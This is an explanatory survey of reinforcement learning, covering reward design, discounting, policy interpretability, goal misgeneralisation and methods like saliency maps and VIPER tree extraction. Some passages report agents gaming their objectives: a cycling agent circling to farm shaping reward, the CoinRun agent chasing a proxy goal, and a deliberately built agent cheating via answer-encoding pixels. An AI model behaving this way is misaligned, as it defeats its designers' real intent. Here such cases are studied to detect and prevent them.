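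Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, used this limitation to dispute Silver and colleagues' hypothesis. They argue that learning from one reward is the special case, not learning with several objectives as Silver and colleagues had claimed, because a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change, and can report which trade-off led to a bad decision. They add that animals have distinct drives on different time scales, such as pain, which requires an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours.

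They concede that a single objective can give rise to several, since evolution selects only for reproductive success yet produced animals with many drives. But they argue that designers shouldn't wait for this to happen when they can specify several objectives directly.

Several rewards together can express more than a single reward. Miura, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), proved that some collection of rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the cleaning robot, counting sweeping and mopping separately and requiring a minimum of each is enough. Bowling and colleagues argue that this extra power always comes from breaking at least one axiom. The agent still has to choose one action at a time, so it needs a rule for combining its objectives. If that rule is fixed and satisfies the axioms, a single reward would work equally well. The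 case for several rewards is strongest when the owner hasn't settled the trade-off yet or wants a hard limit.

### Goals about what is possible

The instruction "always be able to return to the start" concerns what a robot could do, whether or not it ever goes back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. In a familiar house, the owner can list the places from which the robot can't get back, such as the bottom of a step, and attach a penalty to each, but the list is different in another house. Skalse and Abate proved that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in a single environment, but that no single reward works in every environment unless the task only appears to be modal.

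They find the house-by-house solution unsatisfactory because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is meant to do without. They also give a reason to want a modal goal. A robot trained in an imperfect simulator is safer if it avoids places from which it could easily fall than if it only avoids falling. Researchers have built special algorithms for some modal, risk-sensitive and multi-objective tasks, so a goal that no Markov reward can express may still be learnable.

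### Many rewards, one policy

The opposite problem is that many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Researchers encountered this problem while trying to speed up learning. When an agent receives a reward only at the end of a long task, designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called shaping, but these can mislead the agent. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to cycle to a goal but rode in circles instead, collecting the same shaping reward repeatedly.

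Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe form of shaping in 1999. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step the quantity that the lecture notes *Inverse RL* write as

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, at the same discount. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, all the potentials cancel except −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore lowers the value of each state by its potential, whatever the policy. All the action values in a state fall by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other addition that depends only on the step will change the optimal policy for some transitions and rewards.

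A good potential can make a problem much easier. Suppose the workshop uses the optimal values at γ = 0.9 as potentials, 77.1 for Good and 64.4 for Worn. The expected shaped reward is then 0 for running a Good machine, 0 for repairing a Worn one and −2.4 for running a Worn one, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would now repair a Worn machine. The optimal values are unknown at the start of learning, so *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current estimates as potentials, and proves that the method converges when the values are stored in a table.

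This freedom makes it harder to infer a goal from behaviour, because a workshop with the original rewards and one with the shaped rewards act identically. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result of Ng, Harada and Russell by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies. The discount factor adds to the ambiguity. A workshop that repairs its machine may have γ = 0.9 and a repair bill of 5, but one with γ = 0.5 would also repair its machine if the bill were less than 1.

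### Three meanings of the discount factor

Under the axioms, γ is part of the goal because it measures how much a delay matters. For example, an owner who could invest money at interest has a reason to prefer earning it sooner. γ can also represent the probability that the process continues, as in Shapley's games, and it is then a property of the environment.

On a third reading, γ is a setting of the learning method. Suppose the workshop evaluates its results with γ = 0.99 and is considering a premium oil that costs 2 more per run. The oil does nothing, but the machine survived five trial runs with it, which happens about a third of the time (0.8⁵) anyway. From these runs, the workshop estimates that the oil prevents wear completely. The table gives the estimated values of a Good machine when the workshop plans with different discount factors.

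| γ used for planning | Best plan with ordinary oil | Premium oil, as estimated | Resulting decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0 | 16.0 | Ordinary oil, never repair |
| 0.7 | 27.2 | 26.7 | Ordinary oil, repair when Worn |
| 0.99 | 752.1 | 800.0 | Premium oil |

Planning at 0.99 multiplies a mistaken estimate over a long future, so the workshop buys the oil and earns about 5.8 per step instead of 7.5. Planning at 0.7 gives the right decision, even though the workshop's real discount factor is 0.99. Nan Jiang and colleagues argued more generally in 2015 that an agent with little data may do better by planning with a smaller γ than the one used to evaluate it, because fewer policies can then look optimal by accident. Ron Amit and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for several TD methods, lowering γ is equivalent to keeping it and adding an explicit penalty to the training loss, a common protection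 against fitting chance variation. They found that the benefit depends on the amount and distribution of the data.

On this reading, the discount factor is a tool, like the step size, and is not part of the designer's goal. It is therefore not odd to train an Atari player with discounted rewards and report its undiscounted score.

### Average reward as a rival

Some researchers would drop discounting altogether for tasks that never end. When none of the policies that a network can represent is best from every starting state, comparing them requires some average over states. One natural choice is to weight the states by how often the policy visits them in the long run. Let r be the policy's average reward per step and v the average of its discounted values under these weights. In the long run the next state has the same distribution as the present one, so averaging both sides of the Bellman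 equation gives

v = r + γv, so v = r / (1 − γ)

The discount factor multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking. This is strange, as the workshop at γ = 0.5 shows.

| Policy | From Good | From Worn | Average over the states it visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 18.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Repair when Worn | 17.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |

Never repairing is better from each state but has the lower average, because it leaves the machine Worn forever, while the other policy keeps it Good five-sixths of the time. Abhishek Naik and colleagues argued in 2019 that discounted reinforcement learning is therefore not a proper optimisation problem when an agent uses a network or other approximation in a never-ending task, and that average reward should replace it.

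The argument has a gap because a designer can fix the distribution of starting states in advance, and the expected discounted return then ranks all policies, including neural-network policies. But it gives most weight to early rewards, so it is a poor test of an agent that will run for a million steps. Average reward has the opposite weakness of ignoring all temporary losses. Bowling and colleagues' framework includes a compromise. With γ(t) = 1 at every step, one policy is better than another if its expected total reward eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. A workshop that delays its first repair by a thousand steps then ranks below one that repairs at once.

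Learning without γ needs only a small change to the TD error, which becomes

r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

where r̄ is an estimate of the average reward. V now measures how much better or worse a state is than the long-run average. For the workshop, r̄ is 7.5 and a Good machine is worth 12.5 more than a Worn one. The error for repairing a Worn machine is −5 − 7.5 + 12.5 = 0, and for running it 4 − 7.5 = −3.5, so repairing is the better action.

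In 2024, Naik and colleagues proposed subtracting the average reward in discounted methods too. At γ = 0.99, the values of the workshop's two states are 752.1 and 739.6, and both include a constant of 750. Subtracting the average reward of 7.5 from every reward removes this constant, leaving 2.1 and −10.4. A network then doesn't have to learn the large constant before it can represent the difference of 12.5 that determines the action.

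## Why a trained policy network is hard to interpret

The workshop's optimal policy at γ = 0.9 takes two lines: run the machine when it is Good, and repair it when it is Worn. In cart-pole, a standard exercise, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. A typical policy for this task is a small neural network with four inputs (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and its speed of turning), two hidden layers of 64 units each, and two outputs, one for each direction. With one weight for every connection and one added constant for every unit, the number of parameters is

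(4 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 2 + 2) = 320 + 4,160 + 130 = 4,610

The policy network's 4,610 parameters fit on about ten printed pages, but they are unlabeled, and no single one stands for "the pole is falling to the left".

### What "interpretable" means

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used "interpretability" for several different properties, often without defining it. He wrote mainly about models that make predictions, but his distinctions also fit policies. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all its calculations in a reasonable time. The cart-pole network uses 4,480 multiplications to choose one action. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than twelve hours to do them, and the cart needs a new action every fiftieth of a second. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a plain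 meaning. The workshop's policy is both simulatable and decomposable.

Lipton's third property, algorithmic transparency, describes the training method. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof gives tabular Q-learning this property, but DQN lacks it.

Other researchers accept post-hoc explanations, which give useful information about a finished model without necessarily showing how it works. Lipton notes that people explain their own decisions this way, and that the process that produces a decision may differ from the one that produces its explanation. He describes a system in which one model learns to play a game by reinforcement learning and another, trained on human players' comments, describes the strategy. The comments may be plausible without describing why the first model acted as it did. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) reports that some researchers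 call a model "interpretable" only if people can understand its internal operations, a definition that would exclude this kind of commentary.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no single definition of interpretability can suit every field. An interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with known facts. For example, its output may be constrained never to fall when a certain input rises. It often uses few variables too, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Rudin rejects separate explanations of a black-box model as a substitute for an interpretable one. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere.

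Rudin and Lipton also disagree about whether interpretability reduces accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats her proposal that people should use a black box for a high-stakes decision only after proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Lipton warns that insisting on transparency could mean giving up better predictions, for example in medicine, just to satisfy a prejudice against new methods. Much of Rudin's evidence comes from data with meaningful variables, such as age and number of past crimes. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, which many policy networks take as input.

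Lipton separates the size of a model from the work needed to produce one output. For example, a full decision tree ten yes-or-no tests deep contains 1,023 tests but uses only ten of them to choose any one action. Lipton concludes that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep tree.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured both quantities, using the time a program takes to compute one action and its length in bytes. They first rewrote every policy as plain code that performs one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same type received almost the same scores regardless of how many parameters they had.

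One of their policies controls a car that is too weak to drive straight out of a valley and has to rock back and forth. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity, it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630

push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Even these nine numbers take some algebra to interpret. Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, pushing left scores highest when the car is rolling left faster than about 0.009 per step, and pushing right scores highest at almost every other speed. The policy is roughly to push the car the way it is already going. Seeing this requires knowing that v is the velocity. If the program called its inputs x₁ and x₂ and nobody knew what they were, its size and running time would be the same, but the rule would mean nothing to a reader. Size and running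 time are therefore reasonable measures of simulatability but poor measures of decomposability.

### Difficulties shared with other neural networks

The cart-pole network's inputs are named quantities, whereas DQN's are 28,224 pixel brightnesses. A pixel that shows the ball now may show the background a moment later, so a weight attached to that pixel doesn't measure how much the ball matters. Lipton counts raw inputs as an advantage of deep networks, since everyone knows what brightness is, whereas a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs to perform as well. But the network's hidden layers then have to detect the ball and the paddle and compute their speeds, and nothing marks where in those layers this happens. Kohler and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their Atari experiments by using a version of the games that supplies objects instead of pixels.

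A network is harder to interpret when its units don't each represent a single concept. Suppose a controller needs two quantities, the pole's angle a and its speed of turning b. One network could store a in one unit and b in another. A second could store a + b in one unit and a − b in the other, adding the same constant to both to keep them positive. Its next layer can recover a by halving the sum of the two units and subtracting the constant, and b by halving their difference. Both networks choose the same action in every state, but in the second, each unit responds to both quantities, so reading either quantity requires both units.

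A layer can even carry more features than it has units. For example, the outputs of two units can be plotted as a point on a plane, and three features can push that point in three directions, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1, and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which the next layer can replace with zero. If two features are active at once, each measures only 0.5, so the arrangement works best for features that rarely occur together. These examples show only that such arrangements are possible. To find out what trained policies do, researchers use probes, which are small models trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity.

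A unit's position in a hidden layer has no meaning. Reordering a layer's 64 units, together with their weights, leaves every action unchanged, and there are about 10⁸⁹ possible orders. Two training runs could therefore produce the same policy with their units in different orders.

Training doesn't remove any of this because the objective depends only on what the agent does. The policy gradient contains the probability of each action and the value of that action, but nothing about how the network computed the probability. The network with separate units for a and b has the same expected return as the one with units for their sum and difference. Lipton makes the same point about prediction, where the usual performance measures use only the model's outputs and the right answers. A designer who wants a readable policy has to add that requirement separately, for example by restricting the policy's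 form, as Rudin recommends.

### Small changes that reverse a decision

Neural networks can also be very sensitive to changes that people can't see. Suppose the difference between two of DQN's action values is a weighted sum of its 28,224 inputs, where each weight is either 0.1 or -0.1 and each input is a brightness from 0 to 1. Changing one input by 0.001 then changes the difference by only 0.0001. Changing every input by 0.001, with each change pushing the difference in the same direction, changes it by about 2.8. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change it by less than 0.02. A policy can therefore withstand ordinary noise but fail when someone chooses the changes deliberately.

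Image classifiers have this weakness too, but in sequential decisions the values of the best and second-best actions are often close. For the workshop's Worn machine at γ = 0.9, repairing beats running once more by only 2.4, so a disturbance of 2.8 is enough to reverse the choice. A single mistake reduces the total reward only slightly, but if the disturbance continues and the workshop never repairs the machine, the loss is 24.4. The mistake also changes which states the agent meets next, whereas a classifier labelling separate photographs doesn't affect which photograph it sees next.

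Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for weak points in networks that play four Atari games. For each screen, the method finds the direction of change that most quickly moves the policy away from its current choice. It then combines the directions from ten episodes into the single direction they have most in common. A score between 0 and 1 measures how well the common direction from one set of episodes fits the sensitivities found in another.

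| Game | Fresh episodes, screens unchanged | Brightness and contrast changed | Screens blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

In Freeway, the policy's weak points are nearly the same from one set of episodes to the next. In Pong, the similarity score is only 0.49 even with unaltered screens, so a map of the sensitive pixels in one set of episodes doesn't reliably predict which pixels will be sensitive in the next. Blurring the screens moves the weak points in all four games.

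Korkmaz also examined policies whose training was meant to make them robust against such disturbances. They still had sensitive directions, but in different parts of the screen, and in RoadRunner and Freeway their sensitivity varied more over time than that of ordinary policies. The study measures sensitivity but doesn't report how often the policy's chosen action changes. Korkmaz presents the method as a way to understand the reasoning behind decisions, which seems too strong because the method locates the pixels that could change a decision without explaining what the network computes from them.

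### Is the learned function simply too complex?

A common explanation is that training produces a function too complicated for anyone to follow. In one type of network, each unit outputs zero if its sum is negative and otherwise passes the sum on. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network's outputs are linear formulas in its inputs, like the three scores for the car in the valley. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into regions, each with its own formulas. Researchers can check part of the claim about complexity by counting these regions. If a policy needs fine control, one might expect training to create many small regions along the path it usually takes.

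Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this expectation with PPO on four simulated robots. They trained networks of 18 shapes, with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers, and repeated each experiment five times. They then drew straight lines between successive states of a run and computed exactly where along them each unit switched on or off. They divided the number of switches by the length of the path and the number of units to get a density comparable across networks.

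For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that the paper presents as typical, the number of crossings along the finished policy's path rose by about 50 per cent during training. Since that path is fixed, the density rose by the same proportion. Along the paths the policy took at each stage of training, the density fell, because those paths grew longer as the robot learned to move. Paths made by random actions had densities in the same range as the finished policy's path. A different algorithm, soft actor-critic, gave different densities early in training but a similar pattern later.

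An untrained network thus has about two-thirds as many crossings along this path as the trained one, although it can't make the robot run. Most of the pieces come from the network's size and its random starting weights. Cohan and colleagues conclude that training mainly fine-tunes existing pieces and doesn't greatly increase their number. This weakens the claim that skilled behaviour requires an extremely complicated function. The behaviour could still have a much simpler description than the network that produces it.

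Even so, knowing the number of regions doesn't make the network readable. HalfCheetah has 17 inputs and six motors, so the formulas for a single region contain 108 numbers, and the robot passes from region to region as it runs. Counting regions also ignores how much the formulas differ between neighbouring regions. The experiments covered small networks with named inputs such as joint angles, mostly on tasks with repetitive movements, so the results may not apply to large networks that work from pixels. When Cohan and colleagues trained networks to imitate finished policies instead of learning from reward, they didn't find the general rise in density.

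### Reasons that lie in the future

The workshop policy is easy to read, but it doesn't include the reasons for its actions. A repair pays off only through later earnings, so explaining the line "when Worn, repair" also requires the transition probabilities, the rewards and the discount factor.

A policy network has to output good actions, but it doesn't have to predict what they will lead to. During training, the returns from many runs made some actions more probable than others, and the weights need to encode only those probabilities. A person who looks inside the network for a plan may therefore not find one.

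A network that estimates values contains more information about the future, but compresses it into one number. A Worn machine has a value of 64.4 under the repair policy, and so does a machine that yields a reward of 6.44 at every step forever. You can't tell from the total which rewards it includes or when they arrive.

Explaining a policy can also mean different things. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain one action, a sequence of events or the whole policy. According to the survey, researchers haven't agreed on how to classify this work. A correct explanation of one action can still leave the longer sequence unexplained. For example, it may show that a robot turned to avoid an obstacle but not why the robot is heading to the wrong place.

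### The coin at the end of the level

We can't tell from a policy's good results in training where it will try to go in other environments. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. They used PPO to train a network whose only input was the screen, for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

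For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places that the player could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had required the same behaviour throughout training, so both had earned the same reward. They call this failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong purpose. Image classifiers also rely on features that happen to accompany the right answer in training, but an agent can carry this mistake through a long series of competent actions.

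Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in only the last fifth of the level also found it elsewhere. *CoinRun* (2023) presents an agent that keeps learning in the changed levels without any reward information there and, according to the paper, pursues the coin correctly.

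Even "go right" was only a guess about the original agent's goal, since "go to the wall" would have explained the same runs. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the critic, which estimates values during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a comparison of 950 images showed no clear effect of the coin. Although the actor and the critic shared most of their image-processing layers and learned from the same rewards, inferring the actor's goal from the critic's estimates would have given the wrong answer.

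Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for whether an agent's behaviour is directed at a goal. It compares how well two explanations predict the agent's path, either that the agent pursues some goal or that it merely has a fixed reaction to each observation. On a small grid, a path towards the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, which is why CoinRun needed the experiment with the wall.

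Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) why a few levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may not be enough to stop a policy from learning the substitute. Suppose every level has a return between 0 and 1, and the two goals require different behaviour in only 1 per cent of levels. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best possible return, it may end with this policy. The theorem shows only that this is possible.

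In the experiments, agents had to find cheese or open chests in small mazes. With ordinary training, agents pursued the intended goal in two of the three tasks only when about 10 per cent of the training levels were revealing ones. The third task needed about 1 per cent. The 2 per cent that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese has moved, so training concentrates on those levels. They prove that a policy that nearly minimises its worst-case regret also comes close to the best return under any mixture of the available levels.

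Existing methods only approximate this. In the maze where the cheese usually lay in one corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1 per cent of levels were revealing. The strongest method worked at every share above zero that was tested, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return exactly. On the task with chests, a similar method that had to estimate this return from experience did worse than ordinary training. The approach also assumes that the designer can produce revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them.

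## Explaining policies from outside and replacing them with readable ones, 2016 to 2026

Nobody could have predicted from the CoinRun agent's training scores that it would run past a coin in a new place. Researchers have tried two ways to detect such behavior without reading a network's weights. They can change the network's inputs and watch how its outputs respond, or build a policy people can read that imitates or replaces the network.

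Readable policies make up a large part of the field. Saulières's survey of work up to 2024 lists 54 papers that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate, a readable imitation of a trained network. Half of the surrogates are decision trees. Of the 54 papers, 20 cover policies that divide a task into subtasks, and only 12 of those 20 focus on interpretability.

### Maps of a network's internal states

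The last hidden layer of the 2015 version of DQN produces 512 numbers, from which the network computes the action values. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) recorded these numbers for 120,000 game states. They used t-SNE to draw a flat map on which states with similar numbers lie close together. They then coloured the map by properties such as the ball's position, which they extracted with hand-written programs, and looked for clusters.

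In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. In several clusters of states, the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished, and then it kept the ball above the bricks, where it scores quickly. A separate cluster came from a fault in the game software that lets the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states values as high as those of states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the network groups states partly by what happens next, not only by how the screen looks.

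The map for Seaquest helped explain the agent's poor score of about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers, but earns the reward for divers only after bringing six to the surface. The network's value estimates varied with the oxygen supply and the number of enemies, but didn't rise when a diver was available or on board. The agent never collected more than two divers and sometimes shot at them.

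Anyone can check how many divers the agent collected, but the claim that it mistook divers for enemies is an interpretation, as are the names people give to clusters. Zahavy and colleagues also attribute DQN's success to the way it groups states into a hierarchy. The maps can't establish this, because the study doesn't compare DQN with a similar network that lacks the hierarchy.

### Saliency maps

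A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. Zahavy and colleagues made theirs by calculating how fast the network's value estimate changes as each pixel changes. Sam Greydanus and colleagues at Oregon State University introduced another method in 2017. They blurred a small patch of the screen, which removes the detail there, and measured how much the policy's output changed. For a patch centred on pixel (i, j), the saliency is

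S(i, j) = ½ Σ [ z(a) − z′(a) ]²

where z(a) is the network's raw score for action a on the original screen, z′(a) is its score on the blurred one, and the sum runs over all actions. The network turns the raw scores into probabilities only afterwards. Suppose the scores for left, stay and right are 1, 2 and 5. If blurring the ball changes them to 3, 2 and 2, the saliency is ½ × (4 + 0 + 9) = 6.5. If blurring a distant brick only lowers the last score to 4.8, the saliency is 0.02. Repeating this at every fifth pixel of an 80 by 80 screen takes 256 blurred copies. The same formula applied to the critic's single output shows which patches affect the value estimate.

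Before looking at the saliency maps, Greydanus and colleagues guessed what their agents were doing in three games, and they reported that every guess was wrong. In Breakout, the trained agent's map was bright where a tunnel through the bricks could open. In Pong, the opponent's paddle faded from the map during a winning shot, when the opponent could no longer reach the ball.

They also built an agent that cheated, by training a network to predict an expert agent's moves from screens where a few added pixels at the top encoded the right answer. A control network had the same training, but its extra pixels were random, so it had to rely on the ball and the paddle. The two agents played almost identically. About 30 engineering students watched videos of both and judged which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 48 per cent chose the cheating agent and 35 per cent the control.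 With the maps, 26 per cent chose the cheating agent and 58 per cent the control.

This is good evidence that a saliency map can expose a dependence on something that shouldn't matter. The agent's reliance on the extra pixels was easy to see, though, because they had no other role in the game. A bright patch over a brick wall is much harder to interpret.

### Changing the game to test a map

Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen tested such interpretations in the 2020 paper *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They found that researchers often used saliency maps to support claims about an agent's strategy but seldom tested those claims experimentally. For their own experiments, they used versions of Atari games in which they could move or alter individual objects. Moving a column of bricks produces a valid screen with one known difference, whereas blurring produces screens that never occur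 in play.

If the Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels, a tunnel should stand out on the saliency map wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways to move the tunnel, and the bright patch did not reliably follow it. The original brightness therefore depended at least partly on location. Ordinary games alone couldn't have shown this, because the agent usually dug in the same place.

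In Amidar, a game in which the player traces paths around a board, the displayed score was bright on the saliency maps, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its play. Changing the displayed score did change how the agent played, but the size of the effect had little relation to how bright the score was on the maps. Atrey and colleagues recommend treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses to test by experiment.

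Later work mostly improved the saliency maps. The blurring formula can give a high saliency to a patch that has no effect on the action probabilities. If blurring a patch raises all three action scores by 2, the saliency is ½ × (4 + 4 + 4) = 6, nearly as high as for the ball in the earlier example, yet the probabilities stay the same. In 2020, Nikaash Puri and colleagues proposed a measure that counts only a fall in the chosen action's relative score and reduces the saliency of patches that mainly affect other actions. In 2022, Tobias Huber and colleagues reported that maps from the blurring method depended little on the weights of the network's output layer, which determines the choice of action. Measuring the effect on one specific action fixed this.

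These corrections make a map a better record of which pixels affect a decision. The objection about tunnels still applies, because even an accurate map doesn't show which property of those pixels matters.

### Splitting the reward into parts

Reward decomposition explains a choice by its expected consequences. The designer divides the reward into named parts, and the agent learns a separate action value for each. Because the reward is the sum of its parts, the separate action values add up to the total action value. Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues developed this into a method of explanation in 2019.

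For the workshop's Worn machine at γ = 0.9, the reward divides into earnings and repair bills. The rounded figures assume that the workshop repairs the machine whenever it is Worn after the first decision.

| First decision | Earnings | Repair bills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair now | 76.3 | −11.9 | 64.4 |
| Run once more | 72.6 | −10.7 | 62.0 |

Repairing now brings 3.6 more in earnings and costs 1.2 more in repairs, which the total alone couldn't show. But the explanation depends on how the designer splits the total into parts, and in a large problem the numbers are a network's estimates, which may be wrong.

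In 2019, Andrew Anderson and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation, saliency maps and decomposed rewards, on 124 people watching an agent play a strategy game. Only the participants who received both described the agent significantly better than those who received neither. Using both also required much more mental effort, and in some situations these participants predicted the agent's next action worse than everyone else.

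### VIPER: turning a network into a tree

A decision tree displays its whole rule, so a reader doesn't have to infer it from examples. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published the best-known method for extracting one from a network in 2018. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record the states it visits, along with the action it chooses in each.
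2. Give each state s the weight V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a), the gap between the value of the network's policy and the value of the worst action.
3. Draw a training set from the recorded states, choosing states in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Run the tree, record the states it reaches, and label each one with the action the network would choose there.
5. Add these states to the earlier ones, return to step 2, and after several rounds keep the tree that performs best.

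In the workshop, a Good machine allows only one action, so its weight is 0. A Worn machine has a weight of 64.4 − 62.0 = 2.4. The training set therefore contains only Worn machines, where the tree can make a mistake. In cart-pole, states where the pole is about to fall receive far more weight than states where either push would work.

Running the tree in step 4 matters because small mistakes accumulate. Suppose a tree agrees with the network on 99 per cent of the states that the network visits, but every mistake leads to unfamiliar states where the tree fails. In a run of 200 steps, it would complete only about 86 steps on average before its first mistake. Recording the states that follow the tree's mistakes gives it examples of how to recover. VIPER takes this part from DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), an older method for learning by imitation.

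On cart-pole, VIPER's tree reached the maximum score. On Pong, its 769-node tree won every game 21–0. The Pong tree took seven hand-made features as input, such as the ball's position and speed, so it did not have to extract them from the screen image, which is the hardest part of playing from the screen. VIPER also needed smaller trees than plain DAgger to reach the same performance.

Few people would read a 769-node tree in full, but a computer can prove properties of it, and Bastani and colleagues were mainly interested in such proofs. They extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and an automatic check found a case in which the paddle missed the ball. When they made the paddle slightly longer, the check proved that the tree never loses.

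### Making the trees smaller

An ordinary tree compares one variable with one threshold at each node. A rule such as "push right if angle + speed is above 0" has a diagonal boundary, which such a tree can only approximate with a staircase of many tests. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason VIPER's trees are large, and adds that VIPER works only for policies that have action values. Its own trees can test weighted sums of variables, and each leaf contains a linear formula for the action, so the tree can output any force within a range.

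ORCAID groups the states that the network visits, so that common situations don't dominate, and adds small random changes to them. It records the network's action in each state, fits the tree, and merges neighbouring regions that can share a formula. Then it runs the resulting policy and collects more data, as DAgger does. For the car in the valley, it produced two rules that performed as well as the network.

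Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine control tasks with up to 17 inputs and six motors. It generally kept at least as much of the network's reward as three other kinds of readable model, usually with fewer parameters. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, ORCAID took about 30 minutes, while an ordinary tree took 15 seconds. The rules also helped find faults in the networks. On a double pendulum, overriding the network with mirror images of the rules raised the reward in 38 per cent of attempts, by up to 5.0 per cent.

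To compare readability, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models answer 15 questions about each set of rules. The answers usually favored ORCAID's rules, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether people would agree.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start with large trees of up to 1,024 leaves and prune them. Their best method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited nodes, and runs the policy again. If the reward has fallen too far, it puts nodes back, because a rarely visited node may handle an emergency. The table shows the average reward in five of the ten environments.

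| Environment | Network | Tree | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 | 98% |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 | 100% |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 | 156% |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |

In a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power, pruning the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 reduced its reward from 89.8 to 78.4 per cent of the network's. The reward did not fall steadily as the tree shrank, and a tree with 116 leaves kept only 52.4 per cent. Rewards also varied greatly between landings, and the 32-leaf tree averaged 206 points with a standard deviation of 91. If someone picks the best-scoring tree from many sizes, its score may therefore be partly luck, so the tree needs testing again on new landings.

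### Trees trained directly

A designer can also train a tree by reinforcement learning from the start. A yes-or-no test changes abruptly, so the policy gradient can't be used to adjust its threshold. A differentiable tree replaces each answer with a probability. An angle just above the threshold might count as 60 per cent "yes", and one far above it as 99 per cent. The tree's output is the average over all its leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each, so a small change in a threshold changes the policy slightly. After training, the designer reduces each test to its most important variable and turns it into an ordinary yes-or-no question.

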